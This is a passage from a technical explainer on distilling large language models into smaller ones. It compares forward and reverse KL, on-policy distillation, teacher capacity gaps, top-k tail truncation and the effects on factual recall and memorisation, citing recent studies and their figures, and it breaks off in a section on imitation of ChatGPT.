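The sum in the loss above is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, a measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities. It isn't symmetrical, so a developer has to choose a direction:

forward KL = Σᵥ *t*(*v*) log(*t*(*v*) / *s*(*v*))

reverse KL = Σᵥ *s*(*v*) log(*s*(*v*) / *t*(*v*))

Both are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly. They differ in which mistakes they punish when it can't. Suppose the teacher finds two answers equally likely and a third one very unlikely, and compare two imperfect students:

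| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | | |
| Student A | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Student B | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL is lower for student A because it weights each answer by the teacher's probability. Student B nearly drops the second answer, which adds 0.495 × log(0.495/0.01), or 1.93, to its forward KL. Reverse KL weights each answer by the student's own probability and is lower for student B. Student A puts a third of its probability on an answer to which the teacher gives only 0.01, and this adds 0.333 × log(0.333/0.01), or 1.17, to its reverse KL.

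A small student trained with forward KL therefore tends to keep the less likely answers, but it also gives some probability to bad ones. With reverse KL, it tends to concentrate on one good answer and drop others that may be just as good. Student B gives 98 per cent probability to one answer where the teacher's probabilities are about even, which matters if the answers are people's names and only one of them is right.

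Song and Zheng report that other researchers dispute this contrast. Those researchers argue that it does not strictly hold for language models, which choose among separate tokens, and that both directions eventually produce the same result. That is plausible for a student with enough capacity and training to match its teacher. Small students usually cannot, and the preferences in the table apply to students in that position.

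Busbridge and colleagues found that forward KL clearly did better on fixed text. A 546-million-parameter student of a 1.82-billion-parameter teacher had an average next-token penalty on held-out text of 2.42 with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL. The test somewhat favours forward KL because this penalty is also largest when a model gives low probability to the token that comes next. Neither figure measures how well the student writes.

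### The student writes and the teacher scores

The two options described so far train the student on text it didn't generate. In use, the student has to continue its own text, including its own mistakes. Suppose it makes a mistake with probability ε at each token as long as the text resembles its training text, and that one mistake makes every later token wrong too. An answer of *T* tokens then has about ε*T*²/2 wrong tokens on average, which is about 50 when ε = 0.0001 and *T* = 1,000. If the student could recover immediately after each mistake, the average would be ε*T*, or 0.1.

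In this worst case, the damage grows with the square of the answer's length, so doubling the length quadruples the damage. Both the result and its remedy come from research on machines that learn by imitating an expert. The remedy is to let the learner act, then ask the expert what it should have done in the situations it reached. Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues applied this to language models in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), training students on their own summaries, translations and reasoning with feedback from the teacher.

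One training step works like this. The student receives a question and writes an answer, and the training program records the probability that the student gave to each token it chose. The teacher then processes the question and the student's answer in a single pass, without writing anything, and the program reads off the teacher's probability for the same tokens. The loss is

loss = Σᵢ [log *s*(*y*ᵢ) − log *t*(*y*ᵢ)]

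where the *y*ᵢ are now the student's own tokens. Averaged over many answers, this equals the reverse KL at every point in the text. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher 0.03, the penalty is log 20, or about 3. If the student gave another token 0.5 and the teacher 0.8, the penalty is −0.47, which counts as a reward. The program then adjusts the student's parameters to make the penalised tokens less likely and the rewarded ones more likely, and the student answers the next question.

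Thinking Machines gives the example of a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, whose answer is zero because they melt. A 4-billion-parameter student treated it as plain arithmetic. The 235-billion-parameter teacher gave low probabilities to the tokens that began the mistaken steps, so those tokens received the heaviest penalties. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it followed predictably from the earlier steps. Reinforcement learning that checks only the final answer would have shown that the solution was wrong but not where it went wrong.

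The same would happen with a wrong fact. If the student writes that an award went to "Geoffrey Hinton" and the teacher has stored a different name, the penalty falls almost entirely on "Geoffrey". The update makes "Geoffrey" less likely without teaching the student the right name. Suppose the teacher gives "Michio" a probability of 0.9, the student gives it 0.0001, and both give the rest to one other name. Forward KL pushes the student's score for "Michio" up with a strength of 0.9, the difference between the two probabilities. Reverse KL pushes it up with a strength of only about 0.001, because the push is proportional to the probability the student already gives the token. If training scores only the tokens the student writes, "Michio" gets a direct push about once in 10,000 attempts.

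Thinking Machines describes the same limit more generally. Training on written text can introduce tokens the student would never have produced, while reverse KL selects among tokens the student already produces. The company therefore uses on-policy distillation on students that have already trained on the relevant subject.

On-policy distillation has produced impressive results for skills. The best-documented case is Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A student trained on a teacher's answers scored 55.0 per cent on AIME 2024. Further training raised the score to 67.6 per cent with reinforcement learning, which took 17,920 hours of graphics-chip time, or to 74.4 per cent with on-policy distillation, which took 1,800. Thinking Machines then used on-policy distillation to take its own student from 60 to 70 per cent in about 150 steps. It estimated that this took between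 a ninth and a thirtieth of the computation that more training on written answers would have needed, though the figure for written answers is an extrapolation. The teacher in that run was Qwen3-8B, the same size as the student, so the experiment shows that a skill can be passed on with little computation, but not that a large model can be compressed this way.

The Chinese developers Xiaomi and Zhipu also use the method in post-training their MiMo and GLM-5 models and report substantial gains, according to Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*.

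### When on-policy distillation fails

Li and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, also found that a stronger teacher can fail where a weaker one succeeds. Their student was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers. One teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, trained in the same way. The other was a copy of the student given further reinforcement learning on maths. The larger teacher scored slightly higher on maths tests, but the student learned nothing from it. With the smaller teacher, the student closed more than 80 per cent of the gap between its own score and that teacher's.

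Another 7-billion-parameter teacher, made by giving the failed teacher more reinforcement learning, taught the same student well, so size was not the obstacle. Li and colleagues conclude that a teacher has to offer something that the student's own training did not already contain. Two models trained on the same material can make very similar predictions, and the larger one may score better only because it fits that material more closely.

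They tested this by reversing the process, with the 1.5-billion-parameter model as the student after reinforcement learning and its earlier copy as the teacher. The student lost everything it had gained. It fell back to the same level when the teacher was the 7-billion-parameter model, although that model scored slightly higher than the student and a developer judging teachers by test scores would have expected an improvement.

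The other condition is that the two models reason in a similar way. At each point in the student's text, Li and colleagues counted how many of the student's 16 most likely tokens were also among the teacher's 16 most likely. A 1.7-billion-parameter student was tested with two 4-billion-parameter teachers of roughly equal ability, and it learned more from the one whose most likely tokens overlapped more with its own at the start. The overlap rose from about 72 to 91 per cent in a successful run but barely changed in a failed one.

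A developer can repair a poor match by first training the student on the teacher's written answers. In one experiment, training on 200,000 answers raised the overlap from the start, and the student ended up with better scores than one that went straight to on-policy distillation. Using questions from the teacher's own post-training also helped, but it made the student's answers much less varied, so Li and colleagues suggest mixing in other questions.

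Long answers are harder to repair. Students improved most when Li and colleagues capped answers at about 3,000 or 7,000 tokens, and did no better or worse at 10,000 and 15,000. To find out why, they cut off long student answers at various points and let the teacher finish them. The teacher raised accuracy by 37 percentage points when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but by only 2 after 16,000. By then the student's text was so unlike anything the teacher would write that the teacher's guidance was of little use. Song and Zheng likewise note that the theoretical reduction from ε*T*² to ε*T* assumes an expert who knows the right move in any situation.

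More feedback per answer doesn't reliably help either, and which tokens the student learns from seems to matter more than how many. *Not All Disagreement Is Learnable* (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter student that received the teacher's signal on only 5, 10, 30 or 50 per cent of its tokens. Results at 5 or 10 per cent were competitive, and several test scores fell when the share rose further.

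Li and colleagues ran all their experiments on maths. The "new knowledge" their successful teachers provided was skill at solving problems, not facts.

### Teachers that are too strong

A better teacher can also produce a worse student on fixed text. Researchers call this the capacity gap, and the scaling study by Busbridge and colleagues is the most thorough investigation of it. They trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, paired students with many teachers, and measured each student's average penalty on held-out web text. As the teacher improved, the student improved by less and less, and beyond a certain point it got worse.

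The formula that they fitted to 697 training runs shows how this can happen. It has the form

student's penalty = teacher's penalty + mismatch

where the mismatch depends on the student's size, the amount of training and the quality of the teacher. Improving the teacher lowers its own penalty, which helps the student. But it also makes the teacher's predictions harder for a small model to copy, so the mismatch grows. The student is at its best where one more improvement in the teacher would add as much mismatch as it saves.

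The teacher's size mattered only through its effect on the teacher's penalty. A large, briefly trained teacher and a smaller, thoroughly trained one with the same penalty produced equally good students. The relevant gap is therefore between what the two models can learn, which depends partly on how much training each has had, so a developer can't calculate it from parameter counts alone. For the 70-billion-parameter teacher and 8-billion-parameter student in the earlier example, it is worth also trying a mid-sized teacher.

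Busbridge and colleagues also grouped predictions by the teacher's confidence and found that students had the most trouble where the teacher was most confident. A fact stored only in the larger model would produce this pattern, because the teacher would be sure where the student isn't. But the measurement covered all kinds of text, so it can't show how much of the trouble came from such facts.

They also found that distilled students did better than same-size baselines when training text was modest, but with enough text the baselines always caught up and usually overtook them. When the researchers counted the compute used to train the teacher, ordinary training gave the better student at every compute budget. Distillation saves compute when the developer already has a good teacher, as most large companies do.

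### Unlikely tokens and rare facts

Current models have vocabularies of 128,000 to 262,000 tokens, so keeping the teacher's probability for every token produces a lot of data. Hugging Face's *Distilling 100B models 40x faster with TRL* puts it at about 150 million numbers for a single answer of 1,000 tokens. Developers therefore usually keep only the teacher's *k* most likely tokens, with *k* anywhere from 10 to a few hundred, and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1. The tokens they leave out form the tail of the distribution.

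In *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) proved that this loss does not train the student to match the teacher's total probability on the tail. In one of their examples, the teacher puts 0.8 of its probability on four tokens and 0.2 on the other eight. A student that puts 0.4 on the four and 0.6 on the eight, with the same proportions as the teacher within each group, has a rescaled loss of exactly zero, but its forward KL over all twelve tokens is 0.335.

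The effect also appears in training. Khanbayov and Kurban trained a 1-billion-parameter student on an 8-billion-parameter teacher's 256 likeliest tokens, without ordinary next-token prediction. The student ended up with 7.8 per cent of its probability outside those tokens, compared with 2.2 per cent for the teacher and 4.7 per cent for a student trained on the full vocabulary. Adding next-token prediction on real text made the problem about four times smaller, and in most of their runs the choice of teacher and student mattered more. Busbridge and colleagues found a similar pattern. Keeping 128 tokens raised the student's penalty by 0.11, but giving real text a weight of 0.3 in the loss brought it to within 0.01 of full distillation.

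Tail-aware methods put the missing information back. Huang and Wei (2026), in *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation*, treat the whole tail as one extra token and add a term for it to the reverse KL:

*s*_tail · log(*s*_tail / *t*_tail)

For the twelve-token example, the loss is then 0.38 instead of zero, so training pushes the student's tail back down. Huang and Wei tested this on three pairs of models with *k* = 16. In one pair, the student distilled with the rescaled loss scored 68.8 per cent on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, and 23.1 per cent on a set of school science questions. With the tail term, it scored 77.9 and 76.3 per cent. Scoring only the tokens the student wrote, which is simpler and takes less compute, gave 74.6 and 75.0 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from avoiding the damage rescaling had done.

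*Don't Ignore the Tail* (Dasgupta, Cohn and Baldwin, 2026) separates the teacher's most probable tokens from the rest and gives the rest more weight in the loss. A lay summary of the paper reports especially large gains in mathematical reasoning after about a week of training on a single GPU.

Another solution is to store the list of numbers from which the teacher computes all its scores, as the Chinese company DeepSeek does. A developer who has the teacher's final layer can then reconstruct every probability exactly. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher, Khanbayov and Kurban calculate that storing the list takes 8,192 bytes per token, compared with 1,536 for storing 256 probabilities and 303,872 for storing all of them.

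The tail of a distribution is different from long-tail knowledge, which means rare facts. The tail contains the tokens that are unlikely at one point in a text, whether or not a rare fact is involved. After "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful", the word "future" is in the tail of BERT's distribution, though the phrase is common. After "The 2010 IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award went to", a teacher that has stored this rare fact puts most of its probability on "Michio", so even a cut to the ten most likely tokens would keep it.

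The two overlap when the teacher has stored a fact only weakly. The right name may be in the tail, with a probability of perhaps 0.001, among hundreds of wrong names that are about as likely. A method that preserves the size of the tail, as Huang and Wei's does, gives the student no information about which of those names is right. A method that preserves every probability would pass on Sugeno's slightly higher probability, but a student could do little with that.

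Preserving the tail may still help in other ways. Khanbayov and Kurban cite a study of models that use software tools, in which the most likely tokens held 99.99 per cent of the teacher's probability yet omitted some that determined what the model did next. But the gains reported in the tail-aware studies are in maths and multiple-choice exams, which don't test recall of names that only a few documents mention.

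## Copying the teacher's probabilities and the cost in factual recall

A student that matches a larger teacher's probabilities during mid-training gets much better at maths but ends up slightly worse at recalling facts than a same-size baseline. The main evidence comes from He and colleagues, who ran the same experiment at two stages of training and tested reasoning and recall separately.

### The same method at two stages

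The students were OLMo-2 models with about 1 billion parameters, and the teachers were post-trained OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. In the pre-training experiment, the students started from random parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. In the mid-training experiment, students that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens trained on another 60 billion. Both experiments used the same mixture of web pages, academic papers, Wikipedia, Stack Exchange, maths and instructions with answers, so the choice of text cannot explain a difference between the stages.

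At each stage the researchers tried several values of α, the weight on the teacher's probabilities, and both forward and reverse KL. They measured reasoning with six tests, including the school-level maths word problems in GSM8K, and measured factual recall with the three closed-book question sets.

In pre-training, moderate distillation with forward KL improved both reasoning and recall, whatever the size of the teacher. Putting more weight on matching the teacher improved reasoning further, but recall began to fall, especially with reverse KL.

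Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, also found that distillation helps in pre-training. They paired a 1.7-billion-parameter student with 24 teachers, and only the two weakest made it worse on every measure. Even a teacher with the same size and amount of training raised the student's average accuracy by 1.5 per cent. But none of their 15 accuracy tests requires a model to produce a fact without a list of options, so their experiments give little information about factual recall.

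In mid-training, no combination of teacher size, α and KL direction matched the baseline on recall. With the 7-billion-parameter teacher and α = 0.5, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Student | GSM8K | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training | 3.2 | 52.5 | 21.0 | 8.0 |
| Baseline, no teacher | 40.4 | 56.7 | 25.5 | 8.7 |
| Distilled, forward KL | 57.8 | 53.9 | 24.7 | 8.4 |
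| Distilled, reverse KL | 62.1 | 53.1 | 24.1 | 8.4 |

The distilled students learned fewer new facts than the baseline but did not forget old ones. The baseline gained 4.2 points on TriviaQA during mid-training, and the student distilled with forward KL gained 1.4. This 2.8-point difference is small next to the 17.4 points that distillation added on GSM8K, and the baseline's lead was statistically significant only on TriviaQA, one of three recall tests. Scores on SimpleQA, which has the most obscure questions, hardly changed. A model this small answers so few of them correctly that its score has little room to fall, so the experiment is a weak test of what happens to niche knowledge in a larger student.

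Multiple-choice tests of knowledge gave the opposite result. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions in school and professional subjects, the baseline scored 43.6 per cent and the student distilled with forward KL scored 49.5. On a set of school science questions, the scores were 51.1 and 61.9. A model can often work out which of four options is most plausible even when it couldn't produce the answer without seeing the options. A developer who used only such tests would have concluded that distillation taught the student more facts.

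He and colleagues repeated the experiment with another open family, SmolLM2, using a 360-million-parameter student and a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher. The results were noisier, but moderate distillation again helped both factual recall and reasoning in pre-training but only reasoning in mid-training. Few other families allow this comparison, because it requires the partly trained models and the training text as well as the finished model.

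### Why the remaining facts get the weakest teaching

The 7- and 13-billion-parameter teachers did better than the student on every recall test, so gaps in the teachers' knowledge do not explain the result. He and colleagues trace it to where the teachers are confident and which facts the student still has to learn.

They measured a teacher's confidence by the entropy of its next-token probabilities:

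*H* = −Σᵥ *t*(*v*) log *t*(*v*)

Entropy is low when the teacher puts nearly all its probability on one token and high when it spreads the probability out. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.36, while ten equally likely tokens have an entropy of 2.30.

The researchers computed the entropy of the teachers' predictions at about 107,000 positions in 240 training documents. Entropy was generally lower in maths and instruction text than in web pages, papers and Wikipedia. A step in a worked solution often leaves only one sensible next token, but the text before a prizewinner's name usually does little to determine the name. A random token from the maths or instruction text had lower entropy than a random token from the other texts 74 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the teacher's size and stage of training. For recent models from four other families, including Alibaba's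 Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, the figure was 70 to 77 per cent. In every kind of text, a teacher's top guess was also more likely to match the actual next token when its entropy was low.

Next, they recorded the 7-billion-parameter teacher's entropy at the first token of the answer to each recall question, and sorted the questions by entropy into five equal groups. They counted a fact as learned if the student gave the highest probability to the first token of an accepted answer. This is a generous test, since a model could get a first name right and the surname wrong. By the end of ordinary pre-training, the student had learned 67 per cent of the facts in the group with the lowest teacher entropy and 5 per cent in the group with the highest.

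Most of the facts left for mid-training were therefore ones the teacher was unsure of. Entropy is probably related to how often a fact appears in the training text, since rare facts are the hardest for the teacher to learn, but it doesn't measure frequency directly.

The loss function then weakens the teaching of exactly those facts. Let *s* and *t* be the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to the correct next token. At temperature 1, ordinary next-token prediction pushes up the student's raw score for that token with a strength of

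1 − *s*

With forward KL and weight α, the strength becomes

(1 − α)(1 − *s*) + α(*t* − *s*)

The text supplies the first term and the teacher the second. Suppose the student gives the correct token a probability of 0.05, so that the ordinary push is 0.95. With α = 0.5, the push depends on the teacher as follows:

| Teacher's probability for the correct token | Push from the text | Push from the teacher | Total | Share of the ordinary push |
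|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.475 | 0.425 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.225 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.025 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 0.475 | −0.020 | 0.455 | 0.48 |

A maths token that the teacher gives a probability of 0.9 keeps nearly all of its ordinary push, while a name that the teacher gives 0.1 loses almost half. In the last row, the teacher gives the right name a lower probability than the student does, so the teacher's term pushes the student away from that name. The text's term outweighs this until the student's probability reaches about 0.5, the weighted average of 1 and the teacher's probability.

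He and colleagues used a temperature of 2, which changes the numbers but not the pattern. They calculated that the training signal for the facts the teacher was least sure of was about half its usual strength, with either forward or reverse KL divergence. The distilled students also fell furthest behind the baseline on those facts.

The same weakening happens in pre-training, but there the student still has to learn many facts that the teacher predicts with high confidence. Forward KL beat the baseline on the two-fifths of facts with the lowest entropy, which more than made up for slower progress on the rest. By mid-training the student can already recall most of those easy facts, so little of that gain is left to offset the slower progress on the others.

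The push on each token is not weakened equally. It stays at 95 per cent for maths but falls by half for rare facts. A developer might be able to make up for an equal cut with larger updates, but an unequal cut puts rare facts at a further disadvantage in a small model, where updates from common material can already undo what the model has just learned from rare material.

### Copying only where the teacher is sure

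He and colleagues designed Switch Distillation to avoid the weak teaching. For each batch of text, the training program computes the teacher's entropy at every token. On the 20 per cent of tokens with the lowest entropy, the student matches the teacher's probabilities with reverse KL and ignores the actual next token. On the other 80 per cent, it does ordinary next-token prediction without the teacher. The program averages the loss over each group separately and adds the two averages, so each token in the smaller group counts four times as much as one in the larger group.

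If the teacher gives the first token of a prizewinner's name a probability of 0.1 and spreads the rest over many tokens, that token will normally fall in the larger group. The student then gets the full push of 0.95 instead of 0.50. The method adds almost no computation, because distillation already requires the teacher's probabilities.

With the 7-billion-parameter teacher, Switch Distillation raised GSM8K to 69.7 per cent and the average of the six reasoning tests to 44.7, compared with a baseline average of 26.1. It passed the baseline's final reasoning score after 2.5 billion tokens of mid-training, a twenty-fourth of the full run. Its recall was slightly closer to the baseline's than that of the other distillation methods, averaging 29.3 over the three tests, compared with 29.0 for ordinary forward KL and 30.3 for the baseline.

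That is a smaller recovery than the explanation above would suggest. Four-fifths of the tokens, including most of the uncertain facts, were now getting the full push from the text, yet recall recovered only 0.3 of the 1.3 points lost. The variants that He and colleagues tested suggest what else was going on. The table gives the average scores, some of them worked out from the differences the researchers reported:

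| Mid-training method, 7-billion-parameter teacher | Reasoning | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no teacher | 26.1 | 30.3 |
| Forward KL on every token | 36.1 | 29.0 |
| Switch Distillation | 44.7 | 29.3 |
| … with every token counting equally | 39.3 | 30.3 |
| … with the teacher's top guess instead of its probabilities | 38.3 | 30.6 |
| … with a random 20 per cent of tokens copied | 38.2 | 28.5 |
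| … copying 20 per cent chosen from tokens the teacher guessed correctly | 40.3 | 24.2 |

Weighting every token equally returned recall to the baseline's level, and reasoning was still better than with ordinary forward KL. Most of the remaining drop in recall seems to come from the extra weight on tokens where the teacher is sure, which again suggests competition for a small model's parameters. Training on the teacher's top guess for those tokens also left recall at about the baseline's level. A developer who cares more about facts than maths could reasonably choose either variant, though differences of a few tenths of a point could easily change in another run.

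The strangest result is in the last row. When the student copied the teacher on tokens where the teacher's top guess matched the text, its TriviaQA score fell to 44.5 per cent, well below its score before mid-training. He and colleagues do not explain this. The rule may remove many of the teacher's correct guesses from ordinary next-token prediction, leaving a group of tokens in which the most likely guess is wrong unusually often. Training on that group could teach the student to avoid likely answers. Choosing tokens by entropy does not have this problem because entropy is computed without using the actual next token.

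Low entropy is not always a good guide to where a teacher is useful, however. *Token Importance in On-Policy Distillation* (*TIP*, 2026) reports that when students wrote the text themselves, the teacher's entropy was close to zero almost everywhere, averaging 0.031 for a Qwen3 teacher, so entropy did little to distinguish one token from another. *MOPD-Router* (2026) covers students with three teachers, one each for maths, code and following instructions. The maths teacher was the most confident of the three on about 70 per cent of tokens and the code teacher on about 9 per cent, so a rule based on confidence mostly favoured the maths teacher. Correcting for each teacher's usual level of confidence helped only marginally. A teacher can also be confidently wrong, and Switch Distillation would then pass on the mistake without the text to correct it.

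### What remains after post-training

He and colleagues put all the mid-trained students through the same post-training, this time without a teacher. It began with supervised training on example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of a better and a worse answer, came next, followed by two rounds of reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a program can check. The recall columns below give the average of the three tests:

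| Mid-training method | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no teacher | 40.4 | 67.0 | 30.3 | 27.5 |
| Forward KL, 7-billion teacher | 57.8 | 76.2 | 29.0 | 27.4 |
| Switch Distillation, 7-billion teacher | 69.7 | 79.8 | 29.3 | 28.2 |
| Forward KL, 13-billion teacher | 52.7 | 72.1 | 29.0 | 28.4 |
| Switch Distillation, 13-billion teacher | 66.0 | 77.8 | 29.3 | 28.9 |

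The recall gap narrowed with the smaller of these two teachers and reversed with the larger one. The advantage in reasoning shrank but remained large. Switch Distillation had the highest average recall, but its leads over the next-best method on individual recall tests were not statistically significant.

The distilled students caught up because the baseline forgot more in post-training. It lost 2.8 points, while the student distilled from the 7-billion-parameter teacher with forward KL lost 1.6. The baseline's average had been 27.2 before mid-training, so post-training erased nearly all the recall it had gained from 60 billion tokens of curated text. More than half of the loss came in the supervised stage, when the baseline's score on Natural Questions fell from 25.5 to 21.7. The researchers had already lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to limit this forgetting.

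For a developer who uses a similar recipe, distilling in mid-training reduces the finished model's recall little or not at all, and post-training is the bigger problem. With gentler post-training, the baseline might keep its earlier lead.

### Word-for-word memory

A model can also memorize the exact wording of its training text, which is a privacy risk because its output can then reveal personal details. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tested how distillation affects this memorization.

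The researchers took a 12-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family as the teacher and trained it further on a million web passages of 256 tokens each. They then trained two 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia models on the same passages. The baseline was trained with ordinary next-token prediction, and the student was trained only to match the teacher's probabilities, using forward KL. The researchers gave each model the first 50 tokens of each passage and counted the passage as memorised if the model continued with exactly the next 50.

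The teacher had memorised 0.33 per cent of the passages, the baseline 0.17 per cent and the student 0.07 per cent. Over several runs, Borkar and colleagues found 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the baseline had not. The student had memorised only 18 of them. Of the 706 passages the student had memorised, both other models had also memorised 676. These passages tended to be repetitive and easy to compress.

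The student also predicted new text slightly better than the baseline, with an average penalty of 2.85 against 2.87, while the teacher's was 2.75. The improvement was larger in two other model families:

| Family | Memorised by teacher | By baseline | By student | Baseline's penalty on new text | Student's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.33% | 0.17% | 0.07% | 2.87 | 2.85 |
| OLMo-2 | 8.90% | 0.40% | 0.09% | 3.67 | 3.44 |
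| Qwen3 | 3.45% | 0.86% | 0.26% | 3.65 | 3.40 |

Students in the other families got a larger share of their memorised passages from the teacher. Passages that the teacher could recite and the baseline could not made up 13 per cent of what the OLMo-2 student could recite, 27 per cent for Qwen3 and less than 3 per cent for Pythia. An early test of continued pre-training, with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia student, gave a similar overall result, with 1.57 per cent for the teacher, 0.27 for the baseline and 0.06 for the student.

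To find out why distillation reduced recitation, Borkar and colleagues examined 696 passages that the teacher and baseline had memorised but the student had not. The baseline gave the exact words a high probability, although its predictions were much less certain than the teacher's, as measured by entropy. Next-token prediction trains a small model towards the exact next word even when the model has no good way to predict it. A student trained to match probabilities can make a less certain prediction when it can't reproduce the teacher's. The researchers used a temperature of 2, and higher temperatures reduced memorisation further.

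This is related to what happened with uncertain facts in mid-training, where the teacher's own predictions were uncertain. In this case the teacher predicted the passages with high certainty, but the student had too little capacity to copy those predictions.

This does not mean that the student lost 99 per cent of the teacher's additional knowledge. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) distinguishes knowledge, such as knowing that Paris is the capital of France, from memorisation, such as remembering the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France". A student could forget the wording of a biography and still know where its subject was born. A model can also memorise wording without gaining much knowledge from it. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) found this in *FictionalQA*, where they trained models on documents about invented events and then tested them with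 multiple-choice questions. Models trained on structured fact sheets learned the sheets almost perfectly but improved least on the questions. Models trained on varied documents, such as news articles, blog posts and encyclopaedia entries, improved more.

The comparison isn't entirely fair because there were far fewer fact sheets, so the models saw each one many more times. The models also improved on questions about events missing from their training documents, which suggests that part of the gain came from getting used to the style of the material. Even so, fitting a text closely was clearly not enough for the models to use its facts.

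Verbatim memory and factual recall overlap when the exact wording is the fact, as with a telephone number or a part code. Borkar and colleagues tested recitation and general prediction but not closed-book recall, so their results cannot show how many ordinary facts the student kept.

Distillation can also increase verbatim memory. *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025) compared students trained on a teacher's written translations with same-size baselines trained on the original human translations, using five language pairs and collections of 12 to 48 million sentence pairs. The students' output matched the original translations word for word 3.4 per cent more often than the baselines' output, even though the students had never trained on the originals directly. The share of these exact matches that a model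 could produce after seeing at most three-quarters of the source sentence was 57 per cent higher for the students. For example, one student wrote "Trinidad and Tobago national football team" when the part of the Polish sentence it had seen did not yet mention football.

The students also produced 31 per cent more translations that got stuck repeating a phrase, though the increase varied a lot and one language pair showed none. Their translations were still better than the baselines' on average. Dankers and Raunak stress that both kinds of failure are rare in ordinary use.

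The task is a more likely explanation for the disagreement than training on written output instead of probabilities. A source sentence narrows down its translation so much that the translation teachers reproduced 18.4 per cent of the original translations word for word, and all of these went into the students' training text. A web passage has many possible continuations, and the Pythia teacher reproduced only 0.33 per cent. Training on written output does not explain the disagreement by itself, because Borkar and colleagues also trained a student on text that their teacher had written, and it memorised 0.07 per cent of the passages, the same as the student that matched probabilities. It did take more of the teacher's additional passages, 50 compared with 18.

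In the translation study, the student hardly ever reproduced the teacher's words when the teacher was very unsure of a translation, which is consistent with the work on mid-training. This is useful when the teacher's uncertainty comes from a badly translated sentence in its training data, but harmful when it comes from a rare, correct name.

### Sharper output, narrower coverage

Some of the loss depends on how much of the teacher's range the student learns. Cha and Cho (2025) argue in *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models* that a student of a selective teacher produces more typical text and covers a narrower range of possible text.

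Cha and Cho began with points scattered in eight separate clusters. The teacher could describe four clusters and the student only one. A student trained directly on the points spread its probability around the middle, where there were almost no points. They then weighted the teacher strongly toward its heaviest cluster and trained another student on points drawn from the teacher. That student described one region well but did not cover the rest.

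They then tried the same thing with language models, using text from the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 in place of real-world text. A 360-million-parameter teacher trained on 10 million samples of that text, then generated 10 million samples to train a 135-million-parameter student. The researchers made the teacher more or less selective by changing its sampling temperature. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely.

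Cha and Cho used two scores. Precision is the average log-probability that the largest model assigns to the student's text. Coverage, which they call recall, is the average log-probability that the student assigns to the largest model's text, and it does not measure how well the student answers factual questions. For both scores, a number closer to zero is better.

| Student's training text | Precision | Coverage |
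|---|---|---|
| Largest model's own text, no teacher | −5.60 | −4.01 |
| Teacher's text, temperature 1.0 | −4.52 | −4.05 |
| Teacher's text, temperature 0.95 | −3.73 | −4.09 |
| Teacher's text, temperature 0.875 | −2.24 | −4.24 |
| Teacher's text, temperature 0.8 | −0.79 | −4.35 |

As the teacher became more selective, the student's text became more typical and its coverage shrank. At a temperature of 1, the student lost very little coverage compared with the model trained without a teacher. Most of the narrowing therefore came from sharpening the teacher's output, which a developer can avoid. The precision figures need some caution, since the largest model can also assign high probability to bland or repetitive text.

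Cha and Cho did not test factual recall, and their student learned from text the teacher had written, not from its probabilities on existing text. Extending their coverage result to niche knowledge is an inference. The reasoning is that if a teacher seldom writes about an obscure subject, a lower temperature will usually make it do so even less, giving the student fewer chances to learn the related names and dates.

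## Copying the teacher's written answers and the risk of confident errors

A student trained on a teacher's written answers can learn their confident tone without learning the facts. For example, the training set might include the question "Who received the 2010 Frank Rosenblatt Award?" with the answer "Michio Sugeno", a name the teacher learned in pre-training and the student didn't. The text also leaves out the teacher's probabilities, which would show how sure it was.

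Training pushes the student towards the answer anyway, and the penalty can fall in two ways. If the student declines such questions 70 per cent of the time and otherwise names someone, choosing "Michio" once in every thousand names, the right token has a probability of 0.0003 and the penalty is 8.1. If the student memorises this answer, the penalty falls almost to zero, but this helps with no other question. If it merely stops declining, the probability rises to 0.001 and the penalty falls only to 6.9, but a single adjustment achieves this for every question of this kind. The student then names a winner for any award, whether it knows one or not.

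### Models that imitated ChatGPT

In early 2023 many developers were fine-tuning open models on ChatGPT's answers, and the makers of one, Vicuna, put its quality at 90 per cent of ChatGPT's. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested such claims by fine-tuning models with 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of text, mostly conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. Crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which, and rated about 70 per cent of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

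Closed-book questions gave a different picture. These are the percentages of correct answers on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31:

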